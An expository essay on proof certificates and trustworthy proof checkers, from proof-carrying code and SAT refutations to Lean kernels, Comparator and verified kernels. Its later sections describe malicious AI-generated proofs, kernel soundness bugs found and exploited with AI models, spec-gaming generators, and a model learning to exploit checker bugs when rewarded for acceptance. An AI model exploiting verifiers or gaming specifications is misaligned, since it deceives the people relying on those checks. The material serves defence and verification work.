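*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) measured how small the trusted base could become. Java virtual machines had between 50,000 and 200,000 lines of trusted code, and an earlier proof-carrying system for Java had 36,000. Appel and colleagues' system had 2,668, made up of 803 lines of C for the checker and 1,865 lines of axioms and definitions, 1,465 of which describe the instructions of the Sparc processor. More than half of the trusted base is therefore a description of hardware, which no proof checker can compare with the chip. They suggest testing the description by running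 programs both on it and on a real machine.

This approach requires a great deal of proof. By 2001, Appel and his colleagues had about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs and still couldn't handle records whose fields change, a problem that had held them up for over a year. Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a history of the project, says that all the pieces were in place by 2005, six years after the project began. Checking also takes longer. A sample proof of general lemmas, with 4.2 million nodes in its data structure, took 9.4 seconds to check on a 1 GHz computer. A later extension, which required another 366 lines of C, lets the checker verify such lemmas once and reuse them for many programs.

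Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues describe a less radical solution in *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*. They keep the verification-condition generator but prove it sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The recipient then trusts Isabelle and the definitions instead of the generator's code.

### Algorithms that return a witness

Many certificates need no formal logic. McConnell and colleagues describe a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input $x$ and returns an answer $y$ with a witness $w$, which a simple checker can use to confirm that $y$ is right for $x$.

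One example is deciding whether the points of a graph can be coloured red and blue so that every edge joins points of different colours. An ordinary program answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also returns a colouring, which the checker verifies by looking at each edge once. If the answer is no, it returns an odd cycle, which is a closed path with an odd number of edges.

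Suppose a graph has points A to F and edges AB, BC, CD, DE, EA and CF. The program answers no and returns the cycle A, B, C, D, E. The checker confirms that the cycle's five edges are in the graph and that five is odd. This is enough to show that the graph can't be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins points of different colours. If A is red, then B must be blue, C red, D blue and E red, but the edge EA joins E to A, which is also red. Starting with blue leads to the same conflict. The check doesn't depend on how the program found the cycle or on the edge CF.

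The idea is old. Mehlhorn lists the extended Euclidean algorithm among its early examples and claims only that he and Stefan Näher were the first to make it the design principle of a large software library, LEDA, in 1995. They had reason to do so, because a bug in LEDA's test for whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges had gone unnoticed through two years of intensive use.

### Refutations from SAT solvers

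When a SAT solver reports that no assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true, the recipient needs a refutation, which can be written in a format such as DRAT or LRAT.

A triangle with corners A, B and C is also impossible to colour with two colours. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be true if the corresponding corner is red. Each edge gives two clauses, one requiring at least one red end and one forbidding two:

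1. $a \vee b$
2. $\neg a \vee \neg b$
3. $b \vee c$
4. $\neg b \vee \neg c$
5. $a \vee c$
6. $\neg a \vee \neg c$

A DRAT proof lists new clauses until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can make true. Here the proof needs only two lines, the clause $a$ and then the empty clause. The checker tests a new clause by assuming it is false and following the consequences. If $a$ is false, clause 1 forces $b$ to be true and clause 5 forces $c$ to be true, which violates clause 4, so $a$ must be true. Clause 2 then forces $b$ to be false and clause 6 forces $c$ to be false, which violates clause 3, so the formula has no solution.

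DRAT also has lines that delete clauses the proof no longer needs, which saves memory and time. It permits some new clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. A solver can use such clauses to introduce a new variable as an abbreviation.

In DRAT, the checker has to find out for itself which earlier clauses lead to the conflict. LRAT lists them. With 1, 2 and 3 standing for $a$, $b$ and $c$, and 0 marking the end of a list, the same proof reads:

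```
7  1 0  1 5 4 0
8  0    7 2 6 3 0
```

The first line numbers the new clause 7, states it as `1`, and then lists clauses 1, 5 and 4 as hints, in the order the checker uses them. An LRAT checker can therefore be very simple. An untrusted program can convert DRAT to LRAT, because a wrong hint only makes the checker reject the proof.

Such proofs can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that if each number from 1 to 7,825 is given one of two colours, some Pythagorean triple (such as 3, 4 and 5) will be all one colour. Their DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Some checkers for these formats have now been proved correct, and the proof for cake_lpr extends down to its machine code.

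### Certificates for the output of language models

In 2026, several groups proposed attaching certificates to what a language model produces. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) calls its version *proof-carrying output*. An authority publishes a rule $\varphi(x, y)$ that a program can decide for any signed input $x$ and output $y$. The AI system returns $y$ with a proof that the rule holds. Before anyone acts on the output, the recipient validates the proof and records a cryptographic commitment to the query, the rule, the output and the proof on an append-only ledger. An auditor can later use the ledger to establish what the recipient knew and when.

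Avni and colleagues have working implementations for three case studies: computing a tax, checking that an autonomous vehicle complies with rules, and explaining recommendations. Their suggestion that regulators publish small language models trained to write the proofs is still a proposal. They exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of inputs and the correctness of the rule. Since a program can decide $\varphi$, the recipient could in principle evaluate it without a proof. In simple cases such as a tax calculation, the audit record may well be more useful than the certificate.

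*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes certificates for the computations around a model. One applies to an answer that a model bases on retrieved documents. Other models split the answer into claims and judge whether the documents support or contradict each one. Lean then checks that the total weight of contradicted claims stays below a limit. The certificate is still valid if a model misjudges whether the documents support a claim.

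Koomullil has compiled 22 types of certificate in Lean and tested three families of them in experiments. The document check caught every contradiction he inserted into a public question set, but it also wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. He had revised the hypotheses over several versions of this experiment, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than the perfect score. Another check covers an AI agent's actions on a file system. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions inserted for the test, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but the target was 95%. The actions that got through showed that the safety conditions were missing clauses, so the weakness was in the specification and not in Lean's checking.

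The "Universal Assurance Card", which is supposed to accompany each response and combine all the certificates, exists only as a specification. The two completed cards in the paper use invented numbers. Koomullil has compiled the two-layer case of the theorem that combines guarantees across a pipeline, but has only specified the general case.

All of these schemes depend on models being able to produce certificates. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks in which an AI agent had to convince a formal verifier. On the 36 tasks that required the agent to find and submit a single certificate, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25 on average over three runs, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra just under 20. On a second group of 24 tasks, which used Lean, the program verifier Dafny or DRAT, they solved 16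 and about 12. These rates probably understate performance on ordinary work, because the study kept only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed. Many failures also had little to do with mathematics. In a third group of tasks, which required several rounds of messages, 44% of Sol's failed runs and 58% of Terra's involved mistakes with the protocol, tools or resources. A team that demands certificates should therefore give the model the exact format and let it run the checker before submitting.

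### Comparing with a source or demanding a certificate

If a trusted program already does the job and the new one only has to be faster or run elsewhere, comparing the two is usually the better choice. The old program defines all the required behaviour, so nobody has to write a separate specification, and the generator only has to produce code. Necula could validate GCC without changing it, whereas Touchstone had to emit types and invariants. However, the validator must find the relation between the programs itself, which makes it larger and leads to false alarms when the generator does something unexpected.

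A certificate makes more sense when there is no such program, or when the recipient needs only one property, such as memory safety, from code whose behaviour may otherwise vary. It also suits code with many recipients, because the producer searches for the proof once and each recipient only has to check it. The drawback is that the recipient must reject even correct code if it lacks a valid certificate.

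A team can also combine the two, as LARK does by requiring a proof that a GPU kernel matches its PyTorch reference. LARK's cost per certificate is worthwhile for a kernel that will run millions of times, but not for a throwaway script.

The evidence can be less than a complete proof. The textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a range that starts with Java bytecode, where the verifier relies on type declarations in the code. One Java implementation in that range also requires loop invariants. A team could ask a model for only the invariants and have a solver construct the rest of the proof. This makes the model's task easier but adds the solver to the trusted base, unless the solver emits its own proof. The valve controller needs no certificate, because a computer can try every input.

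## Checking proofs with a small kernel

Each certificate described so far, such as a graph colouring or a list of clauses for a SAT problem, suits one kind of claim. The most general certificate is a complete proof in a fixed logic, because such a logic can express almost any precise claim and a single checker can handle all the proofs. This works because, as Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, a simple procedure can decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, even though no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof.

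### The de Bruijn criterion

In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn separates automated checking from automated proving and traces the idea of formal checking back to Leibniz and Boole. He built Automath to do only the checking, so its users had to supply every detail of a proof.

Henk Barendregt coined the term *de Bruijn criterion* in a 1997 article, which pqnelson quotes in *On Kernel Size*. The criterion is that proofs should be public and verifiable by a program simple enough for people to verify by hand. Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk add that anyone who doubts a verdict can use another checker they trust, or write one. Wiedijk's *Automath* page offers a modern checker, written in C, for de Bruijn's language.

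Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separates the formal question "Is it a theorem?", which a machine can answer, from "What theorem is it?", which only a person can answer, by judging whether the formal statement means what people claim it means. For the formal question, Pollack wants a program that checks each step against a rule, without heuristics, decision procedures or search. A sceptic can then read this program instead of the proof, which may be far too long for anyone to follow.

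### The LCF design

Complete proofs take up a lot of memory. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) reports that this was already a problem in 1972 for Robin Milner's proof assistant Stanford LCF, which ran on a computer with little more than 1 MB. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and throw away the proofs.

The system defines "theorem" as a protected data type. A program can create a value of that type only by calling one of a few functions, each of which carries out one rule of the logic. For example, one function takes the theorems "P implies Q" and "P" and returns the theorem "Q". It fails if the inputs don't match this pattern. Users can write any other code they like, but the programming language prevents that code from creating a theorem without calling these functions. The proof assistants HOL and Isabelle descend from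 this design.

In both designs, a small *kernel* applies the rules. An LCF system need not produce anything that a sceptic could check elsewhere, so the sceptic has to trust its kernel or rerun the whole proof. Coq and Lean instead build a proof object that can be sent as a file, which makes their design more convenient for proofs from an untrusted generator. Neither design guarantees soundness, as Naskrecki notes in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, because one wrong rule in the kernel is enough to make the system unsound.

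### A two-step proof in the kernel

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose the kernel has already accepted two small theorems about the valve code:

```
cap  : out ≤ hi  → out ≤ 100
fits : out ≤ 100 → out ≤ 255
```

The first holds because `hi` never exceeds 100. The second says that any output up to 100 fits into an unsigned 8-bit variable. A generator now submits a third theorem:

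```
theorem small : out ≤ hi → out ≤ 255 :=
  fun (h : out ≤ hi) => fits (cap h)
```

The last line is the *proof term*. It takes a proof `h` that the output is at most `hi`, applies `cap` to `h`, and applies `fits` to the result. The kernel checks this term using the rules described in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide by ammkrn, who also develops nanoda, an independent Lean checker.

1. The kernel checks that the claimed statement is a type at all. Both comparisons are propositions, so the implication between them is one too.
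2. The proof term is a function. The kernel records that `h` has type `out ≤ hi` and goes on to the body, `fits (cap h)`.
3. The body applies `fits` to something. The kernel looks up the type of `fits` and finds that the argument must prove `out ≤ 100`.
4. The argument is `cap h`. The kernel looks up `cap`, which needs a proof of `out ≤ hi`. The recorded type of `h` matches, so `cap h` proves `out ≤ 100`, as `fits` requires.
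5. The body therefore proves `out ≤ 255`, and the whole function has type `out ≤ hi → out ≤ 255`.
6. The kernel compares this type with the one that the generator claimed. They are equal, so it accepts the theorem.

If the generator had written `cap (fits h)`, the kernel would have rejected it, because `fits` needs a proof of `out ≤ 100` and `h` only proves `out ≤ hi`.

In the comparison in step 6, the kernel can unfold definitions and calculate as well as match text, so it treats 2 + 2 and 4 as equal without a proof. This allows proofs by computation, so the kernel could in principle evaluate the valve code on all 10,201 pairs of inputs. But it also makes the kernel larger, and Barendregt and Wiedijk concede that built-in calculation is somewhat at odds with the requirement that the checker be simple. For example, Lean's kernel can calculate directly with large whole numbers, so users have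 to trust that arithmetic too.

### How small kernels are

Freer and Subramanian put Lean's reference checker at 8,000 lines, which is a lot to read. MadMode's blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* counts over 1,000 lines in the core file of a Lean checker written in Rust, and over 5,000 with the modules it imports. Simpler logics need less code, as Appel and colleagues showed with their 803-line checker. Such counts are hard to compare because some include the parser and the arithmetic and others don't.

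A small kernel can still have bugs. At 20 bugs per 1,000 lines, the rate pqnelson assumes, a 441-line program would contain about nine bugs on average and have about a 1 in 7,400 chance of containing none, yet pqnelson calculates that a program of up to about that length is a candidate for being bug-free. A small kernel is valuable because people can read it closely or write their own. ammkrn says that writing one takes more than an afternoon but is feasible for an amateur. Many people have done it. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, lists 36 entries (some of them variants of one program) in languages that include COBOL and TeX.

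### Tactics, search and AI models

Most people don't write proof terms by hand. They write a script of *tactics*, programs that construct the term. A tactic may rewrite an equation, try hundreds of lemmas or call an external prover. None of this code has to be correct, because its only product is a term that the kernel checks. Aesop, a library that searches for Lean proofs, even relies on a definition that Lean's logic forbids. ammkrn explains that Aesop's developers marked the definition as unsafe, which keeps it out of proofs, and that users can still verify every proof Aesop finds.

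An AI model has the same status as a tactic, whether it writes the proof term directly, writes a script or creates new tactics. Its failed attempts are no reason to doubt a theorem the kernel accepts, though they may be a reason to check more carefully how the proof reached the kernel.

### What the kernel leaves open

In the two-step proof, the kernel only looked up the types of `cap` and `fits`. If the generator had declared `cap` as an axiom, the check would have gone the same way. Lean's kernel admits any well-formed axiom, including a false one, from which any statement can be proved. The placeholder `sorry`, which stands for a missing proof, also becomes an axiom. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the editor still marks a theorem as proved if it relies on another theorem whose proof is incomplete. The command `#print axioms` shows that a proof is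 missing.

The kernel's check also doesn't settle Pollack's question of what theorem was proved. According to Pollack, a reader can answer it by reading only the assumptions, the statement, and the definitions that the statement uses directly or indirectly. The reader can skip the proof's other lemmas, which may number in the thousands.

Definitions need the most scrutiny, because if someone defines "safe" so that every program is safe, a proof of safety is worthless. Paulson considers this a bigger problem for real-world systems than for mathematics, where the definitions usually exist already. He complains that computer security researchers have often formalised their models in dubious ways that favour the result they want. He also argues for readable proofs, partly because a wrong definition can lead to steps that don't follow the expected reasoning.

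Even a careful reader can misread a theorem, because a Lean file can redefine the symbol ≤ so that every comparison holds, or use a character that looks like a familiar one. The kernel is unaffected because it works on an internal representation, but the reader may approve a different theorem from the one the kernel checked. Pollack therefore wants a proof checker to support an official syntax that it can both read and print in a simple, documented way.

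For software, the program in the proof can also differ from the program that runs. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0. If someone models the faulty valve variant with these numbers, its first line `prev - 5` gives 0 for every position below 5, just like the reference code. The kernel would accept a proof that the two versions are equal, although the faulty variant opens a closed valve when it runs with 8-bit numbers. A program written in Lean needs no separate model, but ammkrn points out that users of the compiled program still have to trust Lean's compiler, the C compiler after it, and any annotation that replaces a Lean definition with other code.

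### Receiving an untrusted proof

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For honest attempts, looking at the editor's marks and listing the axioms is usually enough. Malicious proofs need more care because building a Lean file runs its tactics, which can do anything an ordinary program can. They might change the theorem statement on the recipient's disk or add a theorem without sending it through the kernel. Participants in a discussion that Rute (2025) opened with *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* list several such tricks that worked in the past.

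The organisation that develops Lean wrote a tool called Comparator for this situation. The procedure has five steps, including the recipient's preparation. The technical details come from *Comparator*, the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

1. **Fix the statement independently.** The recipient writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. Everything the file imports must be trustworthy. The recipient must not have built any of the generator's files beforehand, because that might have altered the challenge.
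2. **Export the proof as inert data.** The generator supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds it in a sandbox that limits which files the build can change. A separate program then writes the resulting definitions and proof terms out as text. Comparator avoids loading Lean's own compiled files, since an attacker could craft one that compromises the program reading it.
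3. **Replay it.** Comparator sends the exported material through Lean's kernel and, if the recipient wishes, through nanoda as well. With both, a kernel bug leads to a false acceptance only if it affects the two of them. Replaying Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, takes the official kernel about 34 minutes of processor time, so most submissions should take far less.
4. **List the axioms.** The proof may use only those that the recipient permits. Usually these are Lean's three standard ones, which concern equality between equivalent propositions, quotients, and the choice of an element from a non-empty type.
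5. **Compare the statements.** The theorem in the solution must be the theorem in the challenge, and every definition that the statement uses must be the same in both. A solution with a new meaning for ≤ fails here.

Comparator runs the last three steps in reverse order, but this doesn't change the verdict because a proof must pass all of them.

In December 2025, Rute described Comparator as in beta at best and wanted it battle-tested before anyone really needed it. The Lean Language Reference now recommends using it with external checkers as the "gold standard" for high-risk cases, including unaligned AI. The recipient must still trust Lean's logic, the sandbox, Comparator's own code and the challenge file. The sandbox has a known vulnerability. Comparator's developers expect Linux 7.1 to fix it, and their recommended start command guards against it until then.

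When an AI writes the program, the recipient can't write the whole challenge in advance, because the generator has to supply the program. Comparator lets the challenge leave a definition open. For the valve, the challenge could contain an empty function and a theorem that the function respects the range and the step limit. A generator could fill in a function that always returns the previous position. The proof is easy and Comparator would accept it, but the valve would never move. Comparator's documentation warns that solutions to such challenges always need an additional check, possibly by a person.

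Software also lacks the public scrutiny that famous conjectures receive. In the discussion that Rute opened, Timothy Chow argues that the formal version of an arbitrary lemma in a preprint is considerably harder to confirm than that of a well-known open problem. Most software specifications are like the arbitrary lemma because only one team has read them.

### Verifiers that rely on a solver

Many tools for checking programs have no such kernel. Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, turn a program and its specification into logical formulas and send them to Z3, a large SMT solver. By default, neither tool produces a proof that a small independent program could check.

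When Dafny or Verus accepts a program, the result therefore relies on the program that generates the formulas and on hundreds of thousands of lines of solver code, much of it heuristics. Pollack wanted to keep such components out of a proof checker. He recalls J Moore, a developer of the automated prover NQTHM, commenting that for years its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked. Anyone who wanted to believe those results would have done better to read the proofs. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, argues more generally that the last tool in a chain of verification has to be simple, because otherwise each checker would need another to check it.

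In return, the solver finds much of the proof automatically. For the valve, a programmer would write the range and the step limit above the function, and Z3 could probably prove that the function satisfies them without further help. Verus also reads the same Rust source as the compiler, which is an advantage over a Lean proof about a separate model. If that model is large or carelessly written, Lean's small kernel doesn't make the trusted base smaller overall.

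Some tools combine the two approaches. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic, which proves statements about fixed-width arithmetic like that in the 8-bit valve code, gets a refutation from a SAT solver and checks it with compiled Lean code. The recipient therefore has to trust Lean's compiler but not the solver. Since version 4.29, Lean has recorded each such computation as a separate axiom, so a recipient who permits only the three standard axioms will reject the proof.

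Much of the procedure for untrusted proofs also applies to Dafny and Verus. The recipient should keep the specification where the generator can't edit it, run the verifier in a clean environment, and compare the submitted program's specification with the original. Instead of listing axioms, the recipient has to search for `assume` statements, which make the verifier accept a claim without proof, and for annotations that exempt a function from checking.

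## Establishing that the checker can be trusted

Every procedure described so far ends with a program that prints a verdict, and that program may have bugs. In a proof assistant, the worst kind is a *soundness bug*, which lets the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that can't be proved in a consistent logic. Every statement follows from `False`, so whoever finds such a bug can "prove" that a faulty program is correct.

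### The record before 2026

People have rarely found such bugs. The developers of Rocq (Coq until 2025) keep a public list of critical bugs, and in 2020 researchers verifying its kernel put the average at one a year. In the 2016 release, Isabelle's developers closed a gap in its check against circular definitions that had allowed a contradiction. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) concedes that a monstrous new bug could turn up in Isabelle tomorrow. Lean 3, the predecessor of Lean 4, had no reported soundness bugs in its kernel in its entire release history.

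Such counts depend on how hard people look. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the first version of a paper on an independent Lean checker, explains why ordinary testing is poor at finding soundness bugs. Tests mostly catch faults that occur often and do little harm, while soundness bugs tend to occur in code that nobody tested because the developer never thought of the error. A kernel can check millions of proofs written in good faith without triggering one.

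### AI models search the kernels

In 2026, people began using AI models to look for bugs in this code. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. A similar search of Lean followed in the summer.

With help from an AI model, Ramana Kumar produced what looked like a complete Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false, and published it on 25 July. (The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number $n$ by $3n+1$, you always reach 1.) Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix one hour later and released it the same day.

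De Moura's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the acceptance to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel left out a check on certain type definitions. Nanoda made that check but left out a different one. Jeremy Chen had already reported that omission, and the current version of nanoda included the missing check. Both bugs were programming mistakes, not flaws in Lean's logic. The Lean (2026) release notes warn that the kernel bug could be exploited even through Comparator, the tool for receiving untrusted proofs.

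Kumar's proof relied on a nanoda bug that had only just become public. He believes this was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, the Lean developer who reviewed the fix, suggests instead that the timing arose because models strong enough to find the kernel bug had just become available.

Other fixes followed within weeks. The table combines the Collatz case with the faults in Lean's notes for versions 4.32.1 and 4.33.1.

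| Release with the fix | Where the fault was | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Kernel, exploitable only by hostile code in the same process | Comparator unaffected |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Kernel, check on type definitions | Current nanoda unaffected; Lean4Lean had the same bug |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Kernel, test of whether an expression is a proposition | Nanoda accepted the bogus proof; Lean4Lean probably unaffected |
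| 4.33.1 | Kernel, stored results of equality tests | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| 4.33.1 | Lean's runtime, memory corruption on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Nanoda unaffected |
| 4.33.1 | GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers | Kernels that don't use GMP catch the error |

AI models helped find or exploit all four kernel faults. Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the fault in the stored equality results after a search with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for it.

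The proposition test is the most worrying row. Kumar's proof needed a separate bug in each checker, but here the official kernel and nanoda apparently had the same bug, even though different people wrote them.

Version 4.33.1 also added defences. The kernel now checks the rules it generates for each new data type, which it previously installed unchecked. It also rejects numbers that take up more than 128 MB, and Lean now requires a version of GMP without the known bugs.

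In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a string, so a flawless kernel wouldn't have prevented it. The security firm found the fault while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6.

### Keeping the checker small

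A small kernel is easier to review, but it is hard to keep one small because users want speed. The kernel stored equality results to avoid repeating comparisons, and it uses GMP because calculating with large numbers from first principles takes far too long. Both shortcuts led to entries in the table.

Breitner's `mini` is a deliberately naive kernel without such shortcuts. On the public tests of the Lean Kernel Arena, it accepts no invalid proof but gives no verdict on 45 of the 150 valid ones, including Mathlib. A team that only needs to check small proofs might still find such a kernel useful.

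The developers can also simplify the logic itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a "Kernel Logic Renovation" that changes Lean's proof logic to make checkers easier to write.

### Independent kernels and the Arena

A second kernel guards against programming mistakes in the first, as long as it doesn't repeat them. Lean4Lean had the official kernel's July bug because the affected code was ported from the official kernel. Translating a program into another language removes memory errors and compiler bugs but preserves errors in the algorithm. A kernel can also go wrong by using its input without checking it, so kiota, a checker written from scratch, recomputes some facts about data types that other checkers read from the export file, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*.

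Breitner (2026), in *Zulip Chat Archive*, counted five checkers in the Arena in late February, and by late November the Arena had 36. It runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either verdict is acceptable. A checker may decline a test, and the Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declined. False acceptances weigh most in the ranking.

In the late-November results, 27 checkers accept none of the invalid proofs, though some decline several. The other nine accept between one and six. One of the nine is a kernel that Claude Code wrote entirely in Vow, a new language for AI agents. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts, but also reports two false acceptances.

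These nine checkers don't fail independently. Six accept the same invalid proof, which concerns one rule for nested data types. Four of the six appear from their names to be two pairs of related programs, but several developers still made the same mistake. The choice of a second kernel should therefore depend on which tests it fails and who wrote it, as well as its language.

A perfect score has limits too. The tests are public, so developers can fix their checkers until every test passes, and the suite can only include errors somebody has already thought of. The scores also depend on how the Arena runs each program. For nanoda, the Arena can't distinguish a rejected proof from other failures and reports both as rejections, so a crash on an invalid proof would count as a correct answer.

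### Fuzzing

A fuzzer automatically generates and tries large numbers of inputs, including ones nobody has thought of. To test a proof checker, it can randomly change a valid exported proof and give the result to several kernels. If one kernel accepts the proof and another rejects it, a person investigates. This method needs no list of correct answers. Fuzzers have also found many soundness bugs in SMT solvers, which Dafny and Verus rely on.

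Fuzzing works less well on kernels. Most random changes produce a file that every kernel rejects at once, without reaching the rarely used code. Many disagreements are harmless, like those on the Arena's 30 corner cases. If all the kernels share a bug, they agree and the fuzzer reports nothing. An AI model that reads the source and targets a suspicious line avoids the problem of immediate rejection, which may explain why the 2026 searches found so much so quickly. Neither method can show that no bugs remain.

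### Proving the checker correct

A proof about the checker can rule out a class of bugs, including ones nobody has thought of. Projects differ in what they have proved and what they assume.

MetaCoq includes a checker for most of Rocq's logic, written and verified in Rocq. Its developers proved that any term the checker accepts as having a certain type has that type under a formal version of Rocq's rules. The proof assumes that calculation on well-typed terms always ends, an assumption strong enough to imply that the logic is consistent. The proof also leaves out some features, such as the module system. Rocq translates the checker to OCaml, and the ordinary OCaml compiler turns that into the program that runs.

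Candle is a verified version of HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. Its developers, who include Kumar, proved that every statement its machine code exports as a theorem is valid in higher-order logic. They used the proof assistant HOL4 and assumed that a sufficiently strong set theory has a model. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, produces the machine code. Candle can't check a Lean proof, because Lean uses a different logic.

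Lean4Lean is a Lean checker written in Lean. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) reports a correctness proof for parts of the kernel, relative to a formal description of Lean's type theory. POPL's summary of a January 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, mentions large verified parts of the checker and some open problems in the theory. So no one has yet proved that everything Lean4Lean accepts is true, but the work has exposed one soundness bug. Lean's own compiler builds the checker, which takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

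**Con-leche** is also in Lean, and its theorem covers the entire checking algorithm. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that every environment it accepts, meaning a collection of definitions and theorems $E$, has a model $M$ in set theory:

$$\mathit{accept}(E) \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists M.\; M \models E.$$

`False` isn't true in any model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. It doesn't cover Lean's compiler and runtime, which turn con-leche into a running program.

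Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the checker and its proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a false theorem about con-leche. Checking the proof with other kernels can reduce this risk. The Arena's tests include an export of con-leche, presumably with the proof, and nanoda and Lean4Lean both accept it.

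The theorem does not cover completeness. In practice, Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, but it gives no verdict on six of the Arena's valid tests. In November 2026, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared, Lean users chose Con-leche to check it.

**Con-ron** is a Rust translation of con-leche that Breitner made with AI. He used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's algorithm. If con-ron accepts an environment, con-leche's algorithm would accept it too, so con-leche's theorem applies. The proof adds Aeneas's account of Rust to the trusted base, and the Rust compiler builds the program.

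Since version 4.35.0, released in October 2026, users can run these checkers with one command. `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel. Adding `--paranoid` also runs nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche, con-ron and a copy of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

### Why no system certifies itself

Con-leche's proof needs an assumption about set theory because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. By this theorem, no consistent formal system can prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can recognise its proofs.

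Suppose Lean could prove, without extra assumptions, that con-leche accepts every valid Lean proof and that everything it accepts has a model. `False` has no model, so it would follow that no valid proof of `False` exists. Lean would then have proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem is possible only if Lean is inconsistent. A proof like this therefore has to assume something that Lean can't prove. MetaCoq's assumption about calculation and Candle's about set theory serve the same purpose. A system's proof of its own consistency would be worthless anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that one.

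In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino describe what a Lean user has to assume. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent when extended with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets too large to construct from smaller ones by the usual operations. The paper also proves that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean if and only if it is provable in this extended theory. Most properties of software are statements of this kind. Nobody has found a contradiction in the extended theory, and a bug in a checker is a far more likely cause of a false acceptance.

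### From verified source to running binary

A proof about source code also doesn't establish what the computer executes. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a back door into the login program when compiling it. When the compiler compiles a clean copy of its own source, it adds the code for both insertions to the new compiler. Nobody can find the back door by reading source code, because it exists only in the binaries.

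A compiler could do the same to a proof checker, making it accept any file that contains a certain pattern. Reading con-leche's source or checking its proof wouldn't reveal this. An accidental compiler bug could have a similar effect, and is more likely. ammkrn lists the compiler or interpreter of the checker's language among the things a user of an external checker still trusts.

De Moura's answer is to run both con-leche and con-ron. He argues that any remaining unsoundness most likely comes from Lean's compiler or runtime, including its arithmetic for large numbers, and that Rust is very unlikely to have the same bug. Candle doesn't need an ordinary compiler, because its theorem is about the machine code. But the theorem still relies on a model of the processor, and somebody has to run HOL4 on a real computer to check the proof.

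### Are independent kernels enough?

Kernels written by different people are a good defence against accidental errors, but it is disputed how well they protect against generators that look for bugs to exploit. A model that can submit proofs repeatedly and see the verdicts may find an exploit that works on every checker in use, and if its training rewards acceptance, it learns to use the exploit again. The risk then depends on how hard it is to find an invalid proof that passes both kernels and how often the generator may try, rather than on the chance that both kernels miss the same random error.

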